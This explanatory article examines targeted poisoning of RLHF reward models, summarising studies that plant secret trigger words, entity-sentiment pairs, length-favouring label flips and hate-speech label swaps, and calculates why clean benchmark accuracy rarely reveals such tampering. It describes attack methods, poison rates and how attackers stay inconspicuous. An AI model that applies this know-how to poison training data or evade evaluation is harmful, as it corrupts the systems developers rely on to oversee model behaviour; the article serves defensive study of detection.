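# Why Clean Accuracy on Reward-Model Benchmarks Misses Targeted Poisoning

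## How reward models are trained, scored and poisoned

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be higher for better responses. Developers of language models train reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect many such choices, train a reward model to agree with them, and then adjust the language model (called the "policy" in this role) until its responses score highly. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists other uses, including filtering training data and best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

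Anyone who controls some of those picks has some control over the scores. Targeted poisoning is tampering meant to make the reward model misjudge content the attacker has chosen and behave normally elsewhere. Developers usually check a reward model by counting how often it ranks held-out pairs correctly. A well-aimed attack can leave that count almost unchanged because of how the scores arise and what the standard tests contain.

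### From preference pairs to scores

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt with two responses, one of which a person (or another model, or an automatic checker) has labelled better. To turn such pairs into a scoring function, developers typically copy a language model, swap its last layer for one that outputs a single number, and fit the result with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, give the standard form. If $r(x,a)$ is the score of response $a$ to prompt $x$, the probability that $a$ beats $b$ is

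$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

The difference $m = r(x,a) - r(x,b)$ is the margin. If $a$ scores 1.8 and $b$ scores 0.7, the margin is 1.1, and the predicted probability that an annotator would pick $a$ is $\sigma(1.1)$, or about 0.75. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a margin of 3 gives about 0.95.

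Training minimizes the average of $-\log \sigma(m)$ over all pairs, where $m$ is now the score of the labelled winner minus the score of the loser. In the example, the loss is 0.29 if the label names $a$ and 1.39 if it names $b$. The derivative of the loss has size 0.25 for a label naming $a$, which pushes $a$'s margin over $b$ up, and 0.75 for a label naming $b$, which pushes it down. These effects cancel when there are three labels for $a$ to every one for $b$, so the fitted margin reflects the odds at which annotators split. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as *logistic regression on reward differences*. It also notes that adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes none of the probabilities, so a score of 1.8 carries no information by itself.

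### Clean accuracy and its ceiling

Clean accuracy is the share of untampered test pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, write it as

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\in D} \mathbb{I}\big[r(x,y_c) > r(x,y_r)\big],$$

where $y_c$ is the preferred response, $y_r$ the other one, and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Only the sign of the margin counts. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a reward model assigned 4.48 to a correct one-sentence account of Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to a copy with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer text with the same mistake. Against the first wrong answer, a margin of 0.01 earns a full win. Against the longer one the model loses.

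Reward models normally reach 70 to 75% accuracy on pairs that people labelled by preference, because people disagree. The contractors who labelled data for OpenAI's InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports 72% agreement among its labellers and 73% among the researchers running the project.

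Annotator agreement of 73% puts the best possible accuracy between 73% and 84%, assuming each test label comes from one annotator and a perfect reward model always picks the response that most annotators would pick. If annotators split in the same proportion on every pair, each of them sides with the majority about 84% of the time ($0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$), so the perfect model scores 84%. If they are unanimous on 46% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, the perfect model scores 73%. Any other mixture falls in between.

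Real reward models score near the bottom of that range. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) reports 73% for an untampered model on harmlessness data from the AI company Anthropic, and describes this as on par with the best results for the dataset. The untampered models in *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reached 71.8% on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 72.6% on Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit votes. So roughly one test pair in four counts as an error even for an untampered model. In Anthropic's data, a single annotator wrote each prompt and ranked both responses. Several labels per pair would help separate annotator disagreement from model error, and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public datasets that have them.

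### The public tests

Benchmark designers get around the ceiling by choosing pairs whose better answer somebody can verify. Lambert and colleagues did this in 2024 for the four curated sections of RewardBench, which hold 2,985 pairs. Chat (358 pairs) mostly pairs a strong model's answer with a weak one's, while Chat Hard (456) uses trick pairs, such as a polished response to a slightly different question. In Safety (740), the correct response either refuses a dangerous or offensive request or helps with a harmless one that contains alarming words. Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct solutions to math and programming problems with faulty ones. A fifth section, Prior Sets, pools about 17,000 pairs from older datasets, and there the correct answer is simply the one that people preferred.

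Each of the four curated sections counts for 22% of the final score, and Prior Sets counts for half as much, 11%. Individual subsets carry much less weight. For example, the 136 prompts from Do-Not-Answer, which a model should decline, make up about 4% of the total. The best open model scored 89.0 in 2024. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 95% or more for leading models, but many rankings flipped when the inputs were reworded.

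RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, is the successor to RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt comes with one correct response and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% on RewardBench.

| Domain | Prompts | Response that counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | The one that two judge models both rate accurate |
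| Precise instruction following | 160 | The one that satisfies an explicit constraint, such as avoiding a certain letter |
| Math | 183 | The one with the right answer, after a majority vote and a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | The one that declines, beside three that comply |
| Focus | 495 | The one that keeps to the question |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several valid answers, all of which must outscore every invalid one |

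The final score is the unweighted mean of the six domain scores, so each Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as each Focus prompt. Ties is also the only domain where the size of a margin matters, because part of its score depends on whether the gap between valid and invalid answers exceeds the spread among the valid ones. The paper's top model, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, averaged 84.1, with 98.4 on Focus and 66.3 on precise instruction following.

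RM-Bench covers chat, safety, math and code with 1,327 prompts. In most cases GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the wrong response, so a reward model can't do better by recognizing which model writes better. Human annotators confirmed the facts in chat responses, while code was checked with unit tests and math against reference answers. Safety follows the same refuse-or-help rule as RewardBench. Liu and colleagues then produced concise, detailed and Markdown-formatted versions of each response, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Hard" accuracy is measured on the comparisons where the wrong response has the more elaborate style. A leading reward model scored 46.6% on these, which is below chance.

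*Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) still reports results on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, along with three other benchmarks. Newer benchmarks mostly add a measure or cover a new field. *RMGAP* (2026) checks whether rankings hold when the prompt is paraphrased, and *LegalRewardBench* (2026) covers law.

Instead of using a learned reward model, developers can now prompt a general language model to act as a judge, with or without a rubric (a written list of criteria). *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tests the rubric approach on both versions of RewardBench. Learned reward models are still used when a training loop or a best-of-N step needs one number for each of many responses, and they have been competitive on accuracy. Malik and colleagues found that the small Skywork model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 79.5 as a judge. These are research results, and they don't show how much commercial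 laboratories rely on learned scores. Any model trained on preference data can be poisoned through that data, so a fine-tuned judge is exposed in much the same way as a scalar reward model. A judge that is only prompted has no preference dataset to tamper with.

### What attackers target, and who they could be

Published attacks differ in what they make the reward model misjudge. In Rando and Tramèr's work, a simulated attacker adds a secret trigger word to some prompts and labels the more harmful response as the better one. The resulting reward model ranks responses correctly on ordinary prompts but tends to reverse the order when the word appears, whatever the prompt is about.

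Baumgärtner and colleagues chose six entities as targets, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees, and added preference pairs that reward responses for mentioning the entity in a positive or a negative light. The attack uses no trigger, and the planted responses closely resemble the ones that people had already preferred.

A poisoning attack can also target a whole category of content. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) found the pairs containing hate speech about gender, race, origin, sexuality, religion or age and swapped their labels, without adding any text.

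The training loss explains why a few poisoned pairs can be enough. In the smallest attack by Rando and Tramèr, 212 of roughly 42,500 pairs (0.5%) carried the trigger. No other pairs contained the secret word, so no honest label pushed the margin back. An ordinary test set never contains the word either. A brand name will occasionally appear in such a set, and hate speech is common in harmlessness data (a quarter of the pairs that Entezami and Naseh trained on), so a category attack is the most likely of these to noticeably affect clean accuracy.

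Annotators have the most direct access to the training labels. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the labeling company Scale AI to write demonstrations and compare responses. If they had split the comparisons evenly, each would have supplied 2.5% of the labels. A dishonest annotator is hard to spot because honest ones disagree so much. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which also used labels collected through Scale AI, the researchers agreed with each other on the best of four responses about 60% of the time, but with the outside labelers only 38 to 46% of the time. They noted that this complicated quality control. In the 2020 summarization project, dropping the labelers with the poorest agreement did not improve reward-model accuracy, so a developer trying to raise accuracy has little reason to do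 it.

Contributors to public datasets can do more than annotators because they write the responses as well as the labels. They may also reach several models at once. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM, both trained on versions of a single collection of about 80,000 pairs. The collection's publishers removed 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts, after accidentally including them in a public release.

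The remaining group is intermediaries, such as labelling platforms, which could alter any comparison they pass on. Entezami and Naseh studied a related case, in which the training software contains a classifier that finds pairs on the attacker's topic and flips their labels. This happens after the developer has uploaded clean data, so inspecting the dataset beforehand would not reveal the attack.

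### Poison rate and the two test sets

The poison rate is the share of training pairs that the attacker altered or added, but studies do not all compute it over the same total. Rando and Tramèr tested rates from 0.5% to 10% of the harmlessness data. Baumgärtner and colleagues added 3,500 pairs to 349,000 (1%) in one dataset and 2,000 to 44,000 (4.6%) in another. Entezami and Naseh report the share of hate-speech pairs they flipped, from 25% to 100%, which is about 6% to 25% of their whole training set.

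To measure an attack, researchers need a clean test set and a targeted one, whose pairs contain what the attacker chose. Targeted accuracy is the share of targeted pairs that the reward model still ranks correctly. Rando and Tramèr used the same 2,200 or so pairs for both sets. They added the trigger to every prompt in the targeted copy and kept the original labels, so a successful attack lowers targeted accuracy. Baumgärtner and colleagues paired each planted response with the one that people had originally preferred and reported how often the planted response won. Their figures rise when an attack succeeds, and subtracting them from 100 gives targeted accuracy.

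Neither figure means much without a reference model that the tester trusts to be untampered. On Stanford Human Preferences, the untampered reward model of Baumgärtner and colleagues scored the planted positive response above the human-preferred one in 62% of pairs, against 30.5% on Anthropic's data. This may be because a language model wrote the planted responses and they read better than Reddit comments. Entezami and Naseh report no targeted accuracy. They compare score distributions over 1,284 texts related to hate speech, so their results are hard to compare with the others. All of these researchers could build a targeted test because they had planted the target themselves, but a developer who buys labels or downloads a dataset has only the clean test.

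## What poisoned reward models scored on clean tests

Three teams have published clean and targeted results together. In their main experiments, clean accuracy stayed within two points of an untampered reward model's. Accuracy on the attacker's content fell by 25 to 66 points when the target was a trigger word or a named entity. A subtler attack, which made the reward model favour longer answers, moved its preferences by about nine points. All three teams used reward models of 13 billion parameters or fewer and tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset as the training pairs.

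### A secret trigger word

Rando and Tramèr ran the most systematic of these experiments. They started from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, a family of open language models that Meta released in 2023. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred responses in Anthropic's data, including the poisoned ones, and then trained it as a reward model on the harmlessness pairs. They repeated this at six poison rates, choosing at random which pairs to poison, and scored every reward model on both test sets.

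| Poison rate | 7B, clean | 7B, with trigger | 13B, clean | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

The main text once misprints the lowest rate as 0.05%. In the top row, untampered models scored almost the same with and without the trigger, so the trigger has no effect of its own.

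If the trigger reversed every ranking, a reward model with 74.1% clean accuracy would score 25.9% on the triggered set, because it would get wrong exactly the pairs it otherwise gets right. The 7B model with 10% poison scored 27.2%, so the reversal was nearly complete. An attacker would therefore gain little by raising the poison rate above about 5%. At a rate of 0.5%, the score was 42.5%, which means the trigger reversed about two thirds of the rankings if it was equally likely to reverse correct and incorrect ones.

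Clean accuracy doesn't follow the poison rate. The 13B model had its worst clean score at the lowest rate and its best at 5%. Every poisoned 7B model scored higher than the untampered one, including 11 more that Rando and Tramèr trained on differently chosen pairs. Poisoning probably didn't improve them. It is more likely that the one untampered run scored a little low, though the tables give a single figure per setting and no spread over repeated runs. The largest drop in the table, 1.6 points for the 13B model, amounts to about 35 of the roughly 2,200 test pairs.

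Rando and Tramèr used those 11 extra models to test whether an attacker could do more damage by choosing which conversations to poison. In one variant, they poisoned the conversations where an unpoisoned reward model gave the widest score gap between the harmless and the harmful response. This attack was less effective than random selection at a poison rate of 0.5% (49.1% accuracy with the trigger, against 42.5%) but more effective at 3% (29.0% against 38.2%). In the other variant, they poisoned only conversations about murder, then added the trigger to test prompts on all subjects. At a poison rate of 1%, accuracy on those prompts was 36.3%, so the reward model had learned to reverse its rankings well outside the poisoned topic. Clean accuracy for all 17 poisoned 7B models was between 73.3% and 74.8%. Six other trigger strings, including one a single token long, produced similar trends.

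### Brands and groups of people

Baumgärtner and colleagues chose targets that occur in ordinary text. They trained FLAN-T5 XL, a 3-billion-parameter Google model, on Anthropic's helpfulness data and on Stanford Human Preferences. Training a separate model for each combination of dataset, entity and tone produced 24 poisoned reward models, covering six entities and two tones. They also trained one untampered model per dataset for comparison.

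Google's PaLM 2 produced the planted replies by rewriting the ones people had preferred. Most of the added pairs trained the reward model to rank a planted reply above the reply people had rejected. The rest trained it to rank a mention in the wanted tone, and even the rejected reply, above a mention in the opposite tone.

On Anthropic's data, clean accuracy averaged 71.8% after poisoning, the same as for the untampered model, and the 12 individual models ranged from 71.0% to 72.8%. On Stanford Human Preferences, the average moved from 72.6% to 72.7%. But the share of pairs in which the planted reply outscored the human-preferred one rose from 22.2% to 87.8% on Anthropic's data and from 64.7% to 89.8% on the Stanford data. No training pair had compared a planted reply with a human-preferred one.

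The attack's success rate varied by entity. On Anthropic's data, planted praise won at least 94% of comparisons for all six entities, while planted criticism won 71.4% for Coca Cola and 72.7% for refugees. Clean accuracy did not reflect these differences. The models poisoned to favor criticism of Coca Cola and refugees scored 72.2% and 72.3% on the clean test, and those poisoned to favor praise of them scored 71.0% and 72.0%.

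Baumgärtner and colleagues then replaced each entity in the test replies with a similar one, such as Pepsi for Coca Cola or BP for Shell. The planted replies still won 63.8% of comparisons on Anthropic's data and 75.4% on the Stanford data. The win rate depended heavily on the pair of names. On Anthropic's data, praise for Pepsi won 86.4% of the time under the model poisoned in favour of Coca Cola, while replacing the Colombian guerrilla group FARC with Antifa lowered the win rate from 94.0% to 55.7%. The tables don't include an unpoisoned model's scores for the swapped replies, so it isn't clear how much of their success came from the poisoning.

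Length is another possible explanation, since adding a mention tends to lengthen a short reply. On Anthropic's data, always picking the longer reply would select the planted one in 76.8% of pairs. The untampered reward model chose the planted reply in 22.2% of pairs, so it was not following that rule, and the poisoned models chose it in 87.8%, more often than the rule would. On the Stanford data, the rule picks the planted reply in only 56.8% of pairs. Length may have helped the attack on Anthropic's data, but it can't fully explain the attack's success.

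Smaller amounts of poisoned data also had little effect on clean accuracy. With 1,000 added pairs (2.3%) in Anthropic's data, clean accuracy was 71.9% and the planted reply won 86.2% of comparisons. With 2,000 added pairs (0.6%) in the Stanford data, clean accuracy was 72.8% and the planted reply won 78.7%.

One variant of the attack may have noticeably lowered clean accuracy. Baumgärtner and colleagues dropped the pairs about sentiment and kept only the 1,000 in which a planted reply beats a rejected one. The six models poisoned this way with praise on Anthropic's data averaged 70.6% on the clean test, with a spread of 3.3 points, compared with 0.5 in the main experiment. Five models with ordinary accuracy and one at about 64% would produce those numbers. A developer with an untampered model for comparison would notice a drop of that size, but might mistake it for a training run that had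 gone wrong.

### A taste for longer answers

An attacker can also target a general property of responses, without planting any text. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) flipped labels so that the reward model would favour longer responses. Providers often charge for language models by the token (a word or part of a word), so longer answers cost users more. The team flipped 5% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of about 330,000 pairs with harmlessness labels, and trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on it.

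Clean accuracy counts the safer response as correct. The measure for the target is the share of pairs in which the longer response scored higher, called "length accuracy" although neither response is the correct one. That share was 41.5% for the untampered model and 50.2% for the poisoned model, while clean accuracy fell from 69.9% to 69.0%.

The nine-point shift is modest compared with those from the trigger attacks. It took the reward model from a mild preference for short responses to no length preference, yet a policy trained with that reward model gave longer answers than the baseline policy on 73% of prompts.

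Wang and colleagues also tried a cruder attack that flipped labels at random among the pairs where the shorter response had won. The attack reached a length preference of 46.1% with a clean accuracy of 69.9%, the same as the baseline after rounding.

The arithmetic of the Bradley-Terry model helps to explain why scattered flips cost so little. Suppose that a share $p$ of annotators would pick response $a$ over response $b$, and an attacker flips a random share $\varepsilon$ of all labels. The share of labels naming $a$ becomes

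$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.75$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $p'$ is 0.725. The fitted margin shrinks from 1.10 to 0.97 but keeps its sign, as it would for any $\varepsilon$ below one half. Clean accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, so with enough data it would not change. In practice the data are limited, and predictions on close pairs become slightly noisier. An attacker who concentrates flips on one kind of pair can push $p'$ below one half for those pairs, and clean accuracy falls only to the extent that the test set contains them.

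In their main attack, Wang and colleagues used an untampered reward model to screen out the flips that would most disturb the safety rankings. Without the screen, clean accuracy fell to 65.8%. When they screened with a separate harmfulness classifier instead, it fell to 65.4%, a loss of 4.5 points. These are the largest drops in overall clean accuracy that the study reports, and someone with a trustworthy baseline could well have noticed them. An attacker who wants to stay hidden this way therefore needs something close to the developer's own untampered reward model. Wang and colleagues also assumed that the attacker can see the whole dataset, which they list as a limitation.

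The same attack gave similar results on a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, where clean accuracy went from 70.2% to 68.9% and the length preference from 42.2% to 49.9%. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, clean accuracy rose from 60.2% to 60.9%, while the length preference rose from 42.6% to 53.1%. Rando and Tramèr's unpoisoned model scored 73.1% on the same data, 13 points more than Wang and colleagues' unpoisoned model, but the two teams used different base models and training setups. Clean accuracy from another paper is therefore a poor reference for one's own model, because the difference between two unpoisoned models can be far larger than the effect of poisoning.

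Wang and colleagues also tried an inconspicuous trigger, a question that starts with "How". On those questions, the longer response scored higher in 64.8% of pairs, up from 32.9%, and safety accuracy fell from 71.0% to 60.2%. On all other questions, both figures stayed within one percentage point of the baseline.

Judging by the published averages, between 16% and 19% of the test pairs carried the trigger. The poisoned model's safety accuracy across all the questions is about 68.3%, against 69.9% for the untampered model, so an 11-point loss on one common type of question lowers the overall score by only about 1.6 points.

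Their test of a defence shows that a reward model can match an untampered model's clean accuracy and still be poisoned. They removed the 5% of training pairs with the highest loss, on the theory that poisoned labels are hard to fit, and retrained the model. Its clean accuracy was 69.93%, against 69.92% for the untampered model, but its length preference was 49.5%, so more than nine tenths of the attack's effect on that preference survived.

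### Attacks measured in other ways

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies attackers who want particular outcomes to rank above or below all others. It measures success as the share of comparisons that come out as the attacker wants. In its language experiment, flipping 0.3% of the labels for a LLaMA-7B safety reward model brought success close to 100%.

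The paper measures stealth by the fall in overall test accuracy, so the accuracy it reports is clean accuracy. For the language model, it plots this accuracy and describes the loss as minimal, which supports the pattern in the other studies but adds no exact figure. Its threshold for stealth is also generous, since it argues that even a fall of more than 10% need not discredit the data because people disagree about preferences.

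Wu and colleagues ran similar attacks on reward models for simulated robots, Atari games and Amazon product recommendations. Overall accuracy again changed little, but the attacks' success varied. With 1% of the labels flipped, the best attack on the recommendation model succeeded 60 to 70% of the time, and with 5% flipped, it always succeeded. In the Atari games, the best attack succeeded only about half the time with 5% flipped. The safety data Wu and colleagues used came from only 70 annotators, so four dishonest ones could poison nearly 6% of it.

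In *BADREWARD*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) attacked reward models for image generators. Their reward model combines CLIP, a network that places images and text in a shared space, with a small network that outputs the score. They trained it on 13,000 annotated examples. In their main attack, annotators label the images honestly. The poisoned images look harmless to them, but CLIP represents the images as if they contained the attacker's concept.

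Duan and colleagues define five metrics for the attack. One is the share of generated images that show the attacker's chosen attribute, and three compare poisoned images with clean ones. The fifth, "reward overlap", is the poisoned model's average margin on the poisoned pairs. None of the five measures accuracy on held-out human preferences, so the study doesn't show whether an image reward model keeps its clean accuracy after poisoning. That omission matters more because inspecting the labels would not reveal this attack.

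In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) attack direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They target users who make violent requests in angry language, and they want the attack to work on angry phrasings that never appeared in training. They measure how often the policy responds harmfully to phrasings seen in training, to unseen ones and to normal prompts. The rate on normal prompts serves as clean accuracy here, but it measures the policy's answers rather than rankings of responses.

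Clean accuracy could still be computed for such a model. DPO minimizes the same loss as reward-model training, with the score replaced by

$$s(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the trained policy gives to response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for the model before this training, and $\beta$ is a constant. A tester could rank held-out pairs by $s$ and count the correct ones. Dutta and colleagues don't list this among their metrics.

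Entezami and Naseh's platform attack, which flips labels on hate speech, should be the easiest of these attacks to detect on a clean test. Suppose hate speech made up a quarter of the test pairs, as it did of their training pairs, and an untampered model ranked 73% of pairs correctly, both on hate speech and on the rest. If the attack reversed every hate-speech ranking, overall clean accuracy would fall from 73% to 61.5%. Their comparison of score distributions does not show whether this happens in practice. The published results that report both clean and targeted accuracy all come from attacks whose targets are rare in the test set or whose effect is weaker than full reversal.

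### Held-out pairs and public leaderboards

In the table below, each arrow runs from the untampered reward model to the poisoned one, and a range covers several poison rates. Dashes mark studies that don't report clean and targeted accuracy side by side.

| Study and target | Reward model and poison rate | Clean accuracy (%) | Targeted measure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, trigger word | LLaMA-2 7B, 0.5–10% | 73.1 → 74.0–74.6 | Accuracy with trigger: 73.3 → 42.5–27.2 |
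| Rando and Tramèr, trigger word | LLaMA-2 13B, 0.5–10% | 76.6 → 75.0–77.0 | Accuracy with trigger: 76.3 → 45.1–28.4 |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, entities, Anthropic data | FLAN-T5 XL 3B, 4.6% | 71.8 → 71.8 | Planted reply beats preferred one: 22.2 → 87.8 |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, entities, Stanford data | FLAN-T5 XL 3B, 1% | 72.6 → 72.7 | Planted reply beats preferred one: 64.7 → 89.8 |
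| Wang and colleagues, longer answers | LLaMA 7B, 5% | 69.9 → 69.0 | Longer response wins: 41.5 → 50.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, longer answers | LLaMA 13B, 5% | 70.2 → 68.9 | Longer response wins: 42.2 → 49.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, longer answers to "How" questions | LLaMA 7B, 5% | 69.7 → 70.1 (other questions) | Longer response wins on "How" questions: 32.9 → 64.8 |
| Wu and colleagues, chosen outcomes | LLaMA 7B, 0.3% | Plot only; loss described as minimal | Attacker's success: nearly 100 after poisoning |
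| Duan and colleagues, concepts in images | CLIP-based, several rates | – | – |
| Dutta and colleagues, angry violent requests | None (DPO) | – | – |
| Entezami and Naseh, hate speech | 6–25% of all pairs | – | – |

Rando and Tramèr, Baumgärtner and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all measured the clean accuracies in the table on test portions of the datasets they had poisoned, not on public benchmarks. Two of the three studies date from 2023, before RewardBench existed. The claim that a public leaderboard would miss this kind of tampering is therefore mostly inferred from results on held-out pairs. The exception is SAFER, a 2025 study that scored poisoned reward models by benchmark category.

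It is fairly safe to infer that a reward model poisoned with a secret trigger would score normally on public benchmarks. RewardBench and its successors don't contain the trigger, so poisoning could change the score only by altering how the model ranks ordinary responses, and results on held-out pairs show very little of that. The inference is less certain for other targets. Benchmark prompts come from different sources than the training data, and these studies did not check whether poisoning has side effects on unfamiliar prompts. A benchmark with verified answers also has fewer wrong labels than a set of human preferences, so a small real loss might be easier to see on it. A category attack on refusals would also directly affect scores on the safety sections of RewardBench and RM-Bench.

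A leaderboard compares models from different developers and doesn't include the untampered version of a poisoned model. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, all six poisoned 13B models scored at least 75.0% on the clean test and the untampered 7B model scored 73.1%, so a ranking by clean accuracy would put every poisoned 13B model above the untampered 7B one. Even a two-point drop from poisoning would be hard to spot among models that differ by more than that for ordinary reasons.

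The models are also old. FLAN-T5 dates from 2022 and both generations of LLaMA from 2023. Their small size is less of a problem, since the Skywork model that led RewardBench 2 has 8 billion parameters. But developers also train reward models with 70 billion, like INF-ORM, and no one seems to have published a test of a large, poisoned reward model from 2026 that reports both accuracies. Rando and Tramèr found no clear sign that the 13B model resisted poisoning better than the 7B one, and they called for experiments with larger models. Wang and colleagues found much the same at those two sizes. Because the two sizes differ only by about a factor of two, these results are weak evidence for whether a 70B model would be more or less resistant.

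## How large a test set must be to notice a small corrupted category

Overall accuracy is an average over every pair in the test, so the ordinary pairs dilute whatever goes wrong on the few that contain the attacker's target. Suppose that a share $f$ of the test pairs contains the target. An untampered reward model ranks a share $A_t$ of those pairs correctly and a share $A$ of the others. If poisoning lowers accuracy on the target pairs by $D$ and changes nothing else, overall accuracy falls by

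$$\big[(1-f)A + fA_t\big] - \big[(1-f)A + f(A_t - D)\big] = fD.$$

At a 5% poison rate, Rando and Tramèr's 7B model lost about 45 points when the trigger was present. With $D = 45$, a target that makes up 10% of the test lowers the overall score by 4.5 points, and one that makes up 1% lowers it by 0.45. At 0.1% the loss is 0.045 points, or one extra mistake in 2,200 pairs. If a benchmark weights its sections, $f$ is the target's share of the total weight. The 136 Do-Not-Answer prompts carry about 4% of the RewardBench score, so a 45-point drop on them would lower that score by about 1.8 points.

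### The margin of error on one score

Whether anyone would notice 1.8 points depends on how far the score moves by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from an endless supply of similar questions. Another sample would have given a slightly different score. For accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent pairs, the typical size of that variation is the standard error,

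$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A score of 74% on 2,200 pairs has a standard error of 0.94 points, so its 95% interval extends about 1.8 points either way. If accuracy on the target category falls by $D = 45$ points and the category makes up a fraction $f$ of the test, the overall score falls by $fD$. That fall exceeds 1.8 points only if $f$ is above 1.8/45, so the category has to make up about 4% of the test, or some 90 pairs.

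Even then the developer would miss the fall about half the time. If the true fall is exactly 1.8 points, chance makes the measured fall smaller than that as often as larger. The chance that a test detects a real difference is its statistical power, and *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) notes that researchers often take 80% as the minimum. Reaching 80% power takes a fall of 2.8 standard errors, or 2.6 points, and therefore a target share of 5.8%. This assumes the developer knows exactly what an untampered model would have scored.

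The standard error formula also assumes that pairs are independent, but in many preference tests they are not. The Stanford test set that Baumgärtner and colleagues used has 18,000 pairs but only about 2,100 prompts. If the pairs were independent, the interval around a score of 72.7% would be ±0.65 points. If a model always got either all or none of a prompt's pairs right, the test would be only as precise as one with 2,100 independent pairs, and the interval would be ±1.9 points. The actual interval is somewhere between the two. Miller found that the standard error on a reading-comprehension test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages tripled when he accounted for questions sharing a passage. RM-Bench has nine comparisons per prompt, so it needs the same correction.

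### Comparing a suspect model with a reference model

A developer normally doesn't know the right score and has to estimate it with a reference model, which adds a second source of error. Let $V$ be the variance, per test pair, of the difference between the two models' results. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then $\sqrt{V/n}$. To limit false alarms to 5%, the tester reacts only to differences larger than 1.96 standard errors. For a true difference $\delta$ to clear that bar 80% of the time, it has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Setting $\delta = 2.80\sqrt{V/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

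$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85\,V}{(fD)^2}.$$

This is Miller's sample-size formula without the terms for randomness in a model's answers, since a reward model gives the same response the same score every time. Someone who only needs to detect drops in accuracy could use a one-sided test, which requires about a fifth fewer pairs.

If the two models are scored on different samples of pairs, $V$ is the sum of the two variances, $p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)$, or about 0.385 when both score near 74%. This applies when a developer compares a new reward model with a published figure.

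Fewer pairs are needed if both models are scored on the same ones. Pairs that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't show which model is better, so McNemar's test, the standard method for this case, uses only the rest. $V$ is then approximately the share of pairs on which exactly one model is right. At 74% accuracy, that share would be 38.5% for two models with unrelated errors, and using the same pairs would not reduce the number needed. The share is far lower for models trained on nearly the same data. Its value for reward models has to be assumed, and 10% seems reasonable. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), which compares methods for answering questions about videos, some closely related variants differed on only 2.5 to 7.5% of questions.

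The table uses a baseline of 74% and $D = 45$ points.

| Target's share of the test | Fall in overall accuracy | Pairs per model, separate samples | Shared pairs, if models differ on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 points | 1,600 | 380 |
| 4% | 1.8 points | 9,500 | 2,400 |
| 1% | 0.45 points | 150,000 | 39,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.045 points | 15 million | 3.9 million |
| 0.01% | 0.0045 points | 1.5 billion | 390 million |

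Cutting the target's share by a factor of ten multiplies the required test size by a hundred, because the formula squares $f$. At 0.1%, even the shared test needs about 90 times as many pairs as Rando and Tramèr used for training. RewardBench and its successors are far smaller than that. The largest language-understanding test that Card and colleagues examined had 390,965 items, and they estimated that it could reliably detect a difference of 0.11 points, which is more than twice the drop in accuracy caused by a 0.1% target.

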